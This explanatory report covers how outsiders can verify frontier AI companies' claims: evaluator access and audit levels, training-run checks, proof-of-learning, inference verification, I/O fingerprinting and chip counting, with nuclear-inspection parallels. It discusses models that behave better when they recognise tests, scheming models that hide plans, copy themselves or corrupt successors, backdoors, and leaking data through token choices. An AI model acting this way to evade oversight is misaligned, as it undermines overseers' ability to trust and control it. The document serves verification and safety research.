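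AL2 suits models with significantly greater capabilities than their predecessors. At this level, an evaluator can use token probabilities to calculate a model's chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who can only read the model's answers needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. But the evaluator still relies on the company's summary of its training data and can't read the transcripts behind its test results. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now without significant security risks.

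With AL3, an evaluator can check those transcripts and look for signs of deception in the activations. This level is for models whose release depends on the evaluation's outcome, or for cases where technical tools can protect the company's secrets. The evaluator still has to trust that the company handed over complete records and the right model. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. That November OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would analyse its models' internals. The analysis was mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

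The levels are an interpretation of the Code, and Charnock and colleagues warn that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply with it. They also had to rely on public information about what access companies grant. Evaluators have often had less access than even AL1 calls for. For example, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company can't fully make up for one missing kind of access by granting another. A model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that black-box testing is very unlikely to find even if the evaluator has read all the training data. Similarly, an evaluator with only a week can't make much use of a thousand extra documents.

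### Four levels of assurance about a company

Brundage and colleagues propose audit grades called AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The auditor takes less for granted at each higher level.

At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers, defined as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. An AAL-1 auditor could describe the audited model correctly without learning that the company's staff use a more dangerous one.

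AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company, but still leaves some of the company's account unchecked.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research and pilots. The auditor would make fewer assumptions at AAL-3 than at AAL-2, but could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company only at AAL-4. Even then, readers of the report would have to trust the auditor. Rival states would presumably need something close to AAL-4, since each doubts the other's honesty.

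A high access level doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator might spend six weeks with AL3 access to one model and learn nothing about who can copy its weights or how managers respond to warnings. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat an assessment of one component as covering the whole system or company. They also want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. The example company's claim about 2027 would therefore need a rule for models that change after the test.

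### Models that recognise tests

The main argument for looking inside a model is that it may behave better when it notices it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Evaluators with standard black-box access can't make these edits.

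Reading the chain of thought reveals a model's suspicion that it is being tested only when the model writes it down. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs of test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. When it suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tools. It asks for access to at least the raw chain of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to get the equivalent of any access a company's own testers used, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

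The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. The LessWrong post *scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use, and mentions a concurrent paper from DeepMind and LASR with the same result. The post also found that cheap automated measures of scheming were unreliable in ways that became clear only when a person read the transcripts. A verifier with a limited budget may therefore find full transcripts, and time to read them, more useful than activations. The o3 result is still hard to dismiss, because removing the reasoning about tests nearly doubled the misbehaviour, and an evaluator can't tell in advance whether a model will act differently when it recognises a test.

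### Looking at a model before it is finished

A developer can do harm with a model, or suffer harm from it, long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that sets up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tries to corrupt the training of its successor. An evaluator who receives the final checkpoint shortly before release would be too late. Much of the risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all internal use.

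Earlier checkpoints may also contain evidence that the final one lacks. In Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses its moments well and if outsiders can't follow its reasoning. A model halfway through training might still scheme clumsily, or write its plans down. By the end, training may have taught it to hide them. Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training in three ways:

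- In checkpoint tests, the evaluator tests several versions of the model from along the way. The developer can run the tests itself and send back the transcripts, but an evaluator with direct access can follow up on what it finds.
- In data inspections, the evaluator examines what the developer trained the model on, including the attempts and scores from reinforcement learning. Only this can establish whether real training rewarded scheming.
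- In process reviews, the developer hands over a record of each problem it noticed during training and what it did in response.

Process reviews address a problem that a reviewer could miss even with complete access to the training data. If a developer sees alarming passages in a model's chain of thought, training the model on examples of nicer reasoning may be a sensible repair. But if the developer does this every time something alarming appears, it is in effect training the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, and the chain of thought loses its value as a warning. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how many such repairs are too many.

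Apollo is also "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, though it thinks this likely. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in an ordinary training run, so nobody knows what the best test would be. Apollo intends to carry out these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the conclusion. Its case for early access is still strong when the claim is about how a company trained a model, because a verifier can't test such a claim without evidence from the training.

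### Secrets and costs

Deeper access exposes more of what a company wants to keep private. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use token probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture, and that white-box access might allow someone to reconstruct some of its weights. Knowledge of how to get past the model's filters would help criminals if it leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without safety training to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

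Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that fit in a few sentences. Training data is mostly the first kind, so a company can protect it by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. A trick that makes training more efficient is the second kind, and network controls can't protect it once an evaluator has understood it. For this kind, Apollo mainly proposes a confidentiality agreement, which punishes a leak but can't undo one. It also suggests starting with old training runs or with the data from between two checkpoints, where a leak would do less damage.

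Some of the risk depends on where the evaluator works. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that evaluators inside the company can have deeper access, under stronger security controls, than those who test through an external connection. Later techniques may let a verifier check some secrets without seeing them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) treats secrecy as a reason to grant access. It says the company lets a few outsiders study the evidence and report their conclusions because it can't publish everything relevant to safety.

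The other objection is the burden on companies. They need staff to supervise evaluators and set up secure access, and a month of testing can delay a release. If the company keeps changing the model during that month, the evaluator may end up testing a version that nobody uses. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, which suggests that the benefits might outweigh the burden. But those assessments have been shallow, so they are weak evidence about deep ones. Apollo has a better answer for work on earlier checkpoints, which need not delay the release because evaluators can do it while training continues. However, Apollo doubts that help with debugging would make the access worthwhile for companies, since they already look hard for the faults that hurt their products.

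### When access produces no evidence

The title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, states a different objection. The article discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. As with the officers' signatures, a result supports a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false.

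In September 2026, for example, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for three days and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also remarked on being tested in 41–51% of samples. Given these remarks and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

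Passing a test that a model can recognise can be weak evidence that the model is harmless. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would act subversively in real use. A harmless model passes the test 99% of the time, and a subversive one, which usually recognises the test, passes 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is subversive after a pass is still 18.5%. If the evaluator can use access to the internals to suppress this recognition, so that a subversive model passes only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to 7%. If the extra access leaves the subversive model's pass rate at 90%, the company has exposed its secrets without making the test more informative.

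So before asking for access, the verifier should estimate how likely it would be to see a refutation if the claim were false. The parties also need to agree on what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. This may soon matter in the OpenAI pilot. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot's scope, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. If a claim remains undecided because nobody knows how to test it, the verifier can explain that in the report. If it is undecided because the prover withheld the records, the prover should not be able to present the outcome as a pass. Otherwise, the prover would do better to refuse access than to risk a refutation.

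## Checking that declared computing work is what it was said to be

Suppose the company with the 10²⁶ FLOP limit declares a training run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The surest way to check this claim is to repeat the run, which would occupy 10,000 chips for another 90 days. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government checking every developer this way would need as much computing power as all of them combined. A verifier can realistically repeat only small parts of the work, so the prover must not know in advance which ones.

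### From the log to the comparison

The prover starts by logging its work as it goes. For training, the log contains the data in training order, the code and its settings, and a checkpoint of the weights at regular intervals. For inference, it contains the prompts, the answers and the settings. One record might cover the training between two checkpoints, or a batch of answers. If the prover kept only the final weights and a FLOP total, the verifier could not repeat just part of the work.

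Next, the prover commits to each record. It runs the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits. The prover keeps the record and gives the verifier only the string. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same string. So the prover can't rewrite the record later without the verifier noticing, though it may have falsified the record to begin with.

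The verifier chooses which records to examine at random, after the prover has committed to all of them. If the verifier chose earlier, the prover could make sure the chosen records were accurate and falsify the others. The prover may worry that the verifier will pick the records with the most valuable secrets and claim the choice was random. To prevent this, each side can commit to a random number, then both can reveal their numbers and combine them to select the records. Neither side can steer the result, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's.

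The prover then opens the chosen records, and the verifier hashes them to confirm that they match the commitments. If the prover can't produce a record, that counts as a failed check.

Finally, a machine that both sides trust re-executes the record. Both sides must trust it because the prover could program its own machine to return the expected answer, and the prover won't want its weights on the verifier's machine. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a small cluster of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks. For a training record, the cluster loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two rarely match exactly because of small differences in the chips' arithmetic, so the parties have to agree on a tolerance loose enough for honest provers to pass but tight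 enough to catch forgeries.

### How many records to check

Let N be the number of records, d the number the prover has falsified and n the number the verifier checks. Any one false record escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the verifier accepts a chance β of missing them all, it needs

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

checks. (This slightly overstates the number when d is greater than 1, because the verifier never draws the same record twice.) For 10,000 records, the formula gives:

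| False records | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Checks for a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 295 | 22 |
| 10 | 2,589 | 221 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 2,000 |

The 20% column uses the threshold from the earlier deterrence example, in which a prover gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught. Deterring that prover takes far less work than catching it reliably, but even deterrence takes 2,000 checks if the prover needs only one false record.

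Random sampling is therefore good at finding widespread falsification but can easily miss a single lie. The prover decides how many records to falsify and will prefer one big lie to a hundred small ones. If the 10,000 records include ten large training runs, the verifier should therefore check all ten and sample the rest. It can also require the prover to divide each large run into many records, so that a serious lie requires falsifying many of them. If a run has 1,000 segments and the prover has falsified 100, checking 30 at random gives the verifier a 95% chance of finding at least one.

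The formula also assumes that re-execution always exposes a false record. If re-execution exposes a false record only half the time, a verifier who checks all 10,000 records still has a 50% chance of missing a single false one. For AI training, the main difficulty has been meeting this assumption.

### Repeating parts of a training run

The main method for checking claims about training began as a way to settle who owns a model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, considered a thief who steals a finished model and claims to have trained it. The real owner can show the intermediate checkpoints and the data used to get from each one to the next, while the thief has only the final weights and would have to fabricate the rest.

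In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the owner logs this history during training, encrypts it for the verifier and signs it. The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. If the owner started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, because a thief could otherwise train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have started from good weights by luck. The verifier then reruns the training segments in which the weights changed most, on the theory that a forged history must contain a large change somewhere, whereas honest training changes the weights in small steps. Jia and colleagues argued mathematically that working backwards from the final weights to a valid history takes at least as much computation as training. In their experiments, the check tolerated the variation between different hardware and software.

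Checking only the largest changes saves effort, but a forger who knows the rule can spread the forgery over many small changes. Other researchers soon published attacks that fooled the original scheme. A more basic limitation for an AI agreement is that making forgery cost more than training deters a thief, who wants to avoid the cost of training, but may not deter a state hiding a forbidden run. The state has already trained its model and might pay the same again for a convincing false history.

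Shavit adapted the idea to such provers by having the chips make the commitments. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would pause the work, hash the part of the model in the chip's memory and store the hash where the owner can't alter it. The moments have to be random, or the owner could load harmless weights just beforehand. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the prover would have to produce a training history that accounts for every hash they found.

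A large run leaves traces on many chips, so inspectors need to examine only a few. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, if the owner has 100,000 chips that each save a hash every ten days on average. Catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly over the limit in the example, would take 60 chip inspections a year, while catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300.

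The scheme needs security features that many existing chips lack. The chips also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Shavit left open how the verifier can be sure that the history matching a hash is the true one. A prover could claim that the hashed weights were the random starting point of a new run. It could also easily evade a cap on the size of a single run by presenting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. To prevent both, an agreement could require every run to start from weights that a public formula generates from a short seed.

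### Tying a model to its training data

Choi and colleagues divided this open problem in two. A history is faithful if running it produces the declared checkpoints, which re-execution can test. It is unique if the prover could not have found another faithful history that ends in the same weights. Re-execution cannot test uniqueness, because a well-made false history would also pass.

Their protection against false histories is to let the data determine the random choices in training. The prover computes a seed

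s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is a short number that the prover picks so that it can train more than once on the same data. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the prover swaps a single item for another, it gets a new seed, new starting weights and a new order. It therefore can't design data that push the model towards weights it has already chosen, because it has to settle the data before knowing which weights they will meet.

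To test faithfulness cheaply, Choi and colleagues used a side effect of training. A language model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen. They measured this memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

where the loss is a score for how badly the model with weights W predicts a piece of text. M is normally highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d, and then fades. The verifier can measure it by running the model, which is much cheaper than training it. With 1% of the data, the new tests cost about 1.3% as much as the original training, not counting any segments that the verifier decides to repeat.

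Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to a billion parameters. They simulated four kinds of false history:

| False history | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | A jump in the weights at the join, and no memorisation of the data declared before it |
| Invented checkpoints, blended from two real ones | No memorisation of the data declared for them |
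| Declared data that the model never trained on | Too many items without signs of memorisation, even when only 5% were missing |
| Undeclared extra data | An unusually large change in the weights, which re-execution confirmed |

The memorisation test missed the undeclared data completely, because a verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. Re-execution exposed the data when the verifier picked a segment that contained it. But a prover who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments could escape detection, and that can be enough to plant a backdoor. The method still suits checking a cap on computation fairly well, since a company that declares only a quarter of its training run can't hide the rest in a few small additions. It gives much weaker support to a claim that a model never saw instructions for making a pathogen.

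Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap. The model generates much of its training data during training, so the prover can't fix the data and their order beforehand. This excludes much of the later training of current models. The tested models were also tiny by current standards. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it seemed weaker near the end of training.

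Baker and colleagues later described an attack in which the declared "training" program overwrites the weights with finished ones hidden in the data. Re-execution would reproduce the declared result perfectly, although no training took place. As a defence, they suggest making the prover split its program into the standard parts of a training step, which the verifier runs in isolation from one another. They also suggest recomputing some of the results with independent code.

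They also collected other constraints that a forger would have to satisfy. The verifier could require both checkpoints and intermediate results to match, or require the model to improve along the usual curve for its size and data. It could give the prover a number to feed into the computation, which would show that later results didn't exist before the number was supplied. If the verifier can also account for all the prover's chips, the prover has little spare computing power to make a forgery, which puts it in much the same position as the thief in the original scheme.

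Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which of these constraints would be enough, and few have been tested experimentally. None of the methods for verifying training has been proven impossible to fool. The verifier does have one advantage, because the prover has to commit to its history without knowing every test it will face. Verifiers can keep some tests secret, as Shavit says the IAEA does with some of its methods, and they can re-examine stored records years later with better tests.

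### Checking which model gives the answers

A company that has tested a model still has to show that customers get the same one. If the tested weight file and the file on the company's servers have matching fingerprints, the company has the right file, but another model could still be answering requests. The verifier can check by rerunning some customer requests with the declared weights and comparing the results with the answers customers received.

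An honest company would often fail an exact comparison because computers round the results of their arithmetic, which makes the order of the operations matter. With rounding to three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, whereas 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. In a data centre, the order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, although it was set to always choose the top-scoring token.

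In normal use, the software also adds some deliberate randomness to the choice of each token. Karvonen and colleagues turn this into an advantage by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. Many systems add a random number to the score of every possible token and choose the one with the highest total. With the seed, the verifier can reproduce these random numbers exactly. It runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is quicker than writing the answer afresh, and calculates for each token

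δ = (score + noise of the verifier's choice) − (score + noise of the provider's choice).

If both chose the same token, δ is zero, as it is for more than 98% of tokens when the provider is honest. Rounding differences occasionally change the choice between nearly tied tokens, which gives a small δ. A different model or setting gives larger values more often, so the verifier averages δ over many tokens to distinguish such a change from rounding differences.

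The experiments used three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and about a million tokens for each configuration. One simulated provider saved money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The method distinguished this from honest service almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). A subtler change, storing only some intermediate results less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. At a few dollars per million tokens, either check typically costs a few cents or less.

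The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Without one, a verifier can only check whether the answers are about as probable as the declared model would make them. Karvonen and colleagues reduced that test's detection to near chance by adjusting how randomly the 4-bit model chose its tokens, but the same adjustment didn't work against the seeded method.

The method is less reliable when the verifier's chips differ from the provider's. For one model, the simple average then failed to detect a slight increase in randomness or a bug that affected 1% of tokens, although giving more weight to rare, large deviations restored good results. The main experiments varied numerical precision, settings and seeds, but didn't include a provider that had secretly fine-tuned the model. An average over thousands of tokens also reveals little about any single answer, so it can miss rare falsifications. If a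 company used another model for one answer in a thousand, the average would hardly change.

To check individual answers, Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider also save a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations. This method detected the 4-bit model within two tokens. However, the fingerprint shows only that the declared model processed the text at some point, so a cheating provider could produce an answer another way and then run it through the declared model. The two methods therefore work best together.

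Both checks require the model's weights. Customers can run them on open models, but for a closed model the verifier needs access to the weights or to a trusted cluster that holds them. Honest companies have their own reasons to want such checks. For example, Anthropic once took weeks to find a bug that kept its models from choosing the most likely token and made some of them put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

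### The Volkswagen problem

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed it, because the cars did pass. The discrepancy emerged after researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board.

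An AI company could do the same with its models. Karvonen and colleagues note that customers of an open-model provider can already run spot checks by turning off the randomness, which removes the need for a shared seed. This would catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could use the proper model for such requests and a cheaper one for the rest. Baker and colleagues mention code that switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. In these cases the company's software detects the test, so the deception works even if the model itself never behaves differently under testing.

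A verifier can check answers that real customers have already received, much as emissions testers can measure a car on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's software could detect during each drive whether the car was being tested, but a company that has to commit to all its answers before the verifier selects any can't know which ones will be checked. It could still leave answers from a cheaper model out of its log.

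### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes to address this by having devices, instead of the company, make the commitments. The devices sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, hash all the content that passes through, and send the verifier only the hashes. The company stores the content. When the verifier later picks a hash, the company has to send the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same hash.

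The number of checks needn't grow with the amount of traffic recorded. If a fraction f of a very large collection of records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. Cankaya and colleagues use this formula to calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a company that misreports 0.1% of its records.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Passive splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of the signals, so the company can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has tampered with them. The verifier might still guess a very short message by hashing every possibility, since a hash of a single token would leave only about 200,000 to try. The design therefore allows hashing many messages together.

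A company could also smuggle information out through technical details of the traffic, such as unused message fields or the time between messages. To prevent this, the device overwrites the unused fields with random numbers that both sides generate together, and it sends messages on a fixed schedule.

Storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that for a data centre with 100,000 chips that sends out 200 million tokens per second, the company would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The storage estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes no compression and about 200 bytes of packaging around every token.

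Nobody has yet tested the complete device, although most of its components are in commercial use. It doesn't check whether the declared work was allowed, and it relies on re-execution to tell true records from false ones. Because re-execution has to tolerate small rounding differences, a company could hide messages in its choice between tokens that the model rates as almost equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the chips are working at full capacity and that the company controls every answer. Software that always performs its arithmetic in the same order could prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published such software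 for one of its large models.

The design also assumes that the tapped cables are the only way data can leave. A radio transmitter or a signal in the power line would bypass them, so someone has to guard the building, and an undeclared data centre would have no taps. Even a perfect device would record only what crosses the boundary. A company could train a forbidden model inside and leave it there, or have it work on a research problem and send out an answer short enough to hide almost anywhere. To detect either, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips were doing, such as measurements of their electricity use.

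## Looking for computing work that was never declared

A verifier could re-execute all 10,000 records in a company's log, find every one correct, and still miss a forbidden model trained in a building that isn't in the log. Checking more records doesn't help, because a sample of declared records can never contain an undeclared one. The verifier needs evidence that the company didn't select, such as a supplier's sales records, electricity meter readings, or testimony from an engineer who worked on the hidden run.

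It is also hard to know when to stop searching. The verifier can check a declared run by comparing two results, but to rule out any other run it would have to look everywhere the prover could have put a chip. In practice, it stops once it would probably have found a hidden run. It can misjudge that point, as nuclear inspectors in Iraq did when they stopped much too early.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

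Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, and IAEA inspectors visited them twice a year. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. According to recollections published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, inspectors went to only two or three facilities, under heavy escort, and had no idea what was happening behind the 30- to 40-metre-high earth banks that protected the site from air attack. The press had speculated about secret work for years, but the IAEA had no hard information.

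The IAEA found nuclear activities at thirty Iraqi sites after the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. Iraq had declared only one of them, Tuwaitha, as containing nuclear material, and even there much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings. A speaker in PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK* concludes that inspectors have to look for undeclared activities at the places they already know about. Similarly, a verifier who has seen three halls of an AI data centre should ask to see the fourth.

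In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can sign in addition to their existing one. It lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and collect environmental samples outside declared locations. States must also report on their whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. The IAEA believes it would have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings if it had held these powers in 1991.

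The other Iraqi sites are a harder case, because inspectors can use a right to visit only if they know where to go. The IAEA therefore also changed its evaluations, which used to draw conclusions one facility at a time and now cover the state as a whole. It compares the state's declaration with trade journals, satellite pictures, import records and information from other governments. If a country has imported more equipment than its declared programme could use, inspectors ask where the rest went.

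This takes a long time. At the end of 2021, 132 states had both agreements in force, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, but the IAEA had concluded for only 72 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the other 60, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared.

### How the IAEA checked South Africa's past

In South Africa, the IAEA had to check work that was already over. The country had enriched uranium for years without inspections at its enrichment plants, and in 1991 it agreed to declare all its nuclear material. Enrichment splits uranium into a product with more uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and leftover material with less. The amount of uranium-235 that goes into a plant has to equal the amount that comes out, so if the state has hidden some of the product, the declared amounts should not match.

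The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team worked out this balance for two plants. South Africa first offered only the operating records of its pilot plant. The team said this wasn't enough and obtained the accounts, the second plant's records and data on the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. The team was lucky that these existed, because the rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years. The inspectors also chose some of the places they visited, including a military target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they took samples.

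The balances for both plants showed apparent discrepancies. Poor measurement could explain them, since the managers had thought the leftover uranium was worth little and had never set up a proper system for measuring it. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

Six months later South Africa's president announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) adds that the weapons programme had dug two test shafts at the same desert range, where the inspectors had found no evidence of nuclear tests. South Africa's declaration of material still seems to have been complete. The country had melted down the uranium from the weapons and returned it to its atomic energy corporation at least ten days before the agreement took effect. After examining thousands more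 records, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the pilot plant could have produced.

The accounts gave the right quantity of uranium but didn't show what it had been for. A verifier who counts computing operations could likewise get the total right without learning what the operations were for.

The check also depended on South Africa's willingness to go beyond its legal obligations. North Korea cooperated at first too, but less and less as problems came up, and in 2003 the IAEA still couldn't say whether the country's first declaration was complete. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA later concluded that all nuclear material in South Africa was in peaceful use.

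### Counting chips and subtracting work

A verifier can draw up a similar balance for computing. It counts the chips, finds out where they are, calculates how much they could have computed, subtracts the declared work and investigates the remainder:

unexplained work = chips × speed × utilisation × time − declared work

A hypothetical company has bought 100,000 chips, according to its supplier. Inspectors find 96,000 of them in its data centres, and the company can prove that it destroyed another 2,000. The remaining 2,000 are missing. At the speed and 40% utilisation of the earlier examples, the 96,000 chips could have performed about 1.21 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the company's declared work accounts for 95% of this, the unexplained 5% is 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The missing chips could have added 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit of 10²⁶ for a single run.

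The company passes this year. But if the same amount is unexplained next year, the two remainders will add up to 1.7 × 10²⁶, enough for a forbidden run spread over both years. The verifier therefore has to carry this year's remainder forward.

A small error in the utilisation figure can hide a forbidden run. If utilisation were 45%, the unexplained work at the known sites would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier can make the figure more precise by timing the jobs it re-executes. If the company logged a job as taking 1,000 chip-hours and the same job takes 800 on identical chips, the company must explain the other 200. Baker and colleagues list, as one sign of hidden work, declared jobs that seem needlessly slow.

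Larger companies need to account for their computing more precisely, because a forbidden run takes up a smaller share of their capacity. A company with a million of these chips could complete one using 0.8% of its yearly capacity, and it is hard to imagine anyone measuring utilisation that precisely.

To count the chips, the verifier should start from the supplier's list, because the prover didn't write it. Inspectors can check a random sample of the list instead of every chip. If 2,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, a sample of 150 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

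No complete list exists for the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If one owner had all of these in one place, and they were as fast as the chips in the example, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. This is a very pessimistic upper bound on what someone could be hiding. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

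New chips are easier to follow. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement could have inspectors track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this works, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

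### Sending inspectors while the technology is unfinished

Much of the technology for checking chips from a distance doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often take its place. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by exchanging signed messages with servers around the world, because the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret signing key, and current chips may not be secure enough. But inspectors could already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave.

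Access can also make up for missing technology in checking what chips are being used for. Chips used to train a large model together exchange far more data than chips used to answer text prompts. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not train efficiently together. Inspectors would have to confirm the wiring but would not need to see any code.

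Baker and colleagues propose borrowing another IAEA practice, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every other method fails, the operator can switch the chips off and the verifier can check that they stay off.

The argument is convincing for counting and locating chips, which people can do with little equipment, but weaker for identifying what a chip computes, which nobody can see by looking at it. Inspection is also more intrusive than the technology it replaces, because an inspector sees the inside of the building, whereas a signed message might reveal only a chip's region. Scher and Thiergart accept that their approach takes substantial political will. They think governments could verify many agreements even at short notice, although the vast majority of the methods they review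 still need years of research.

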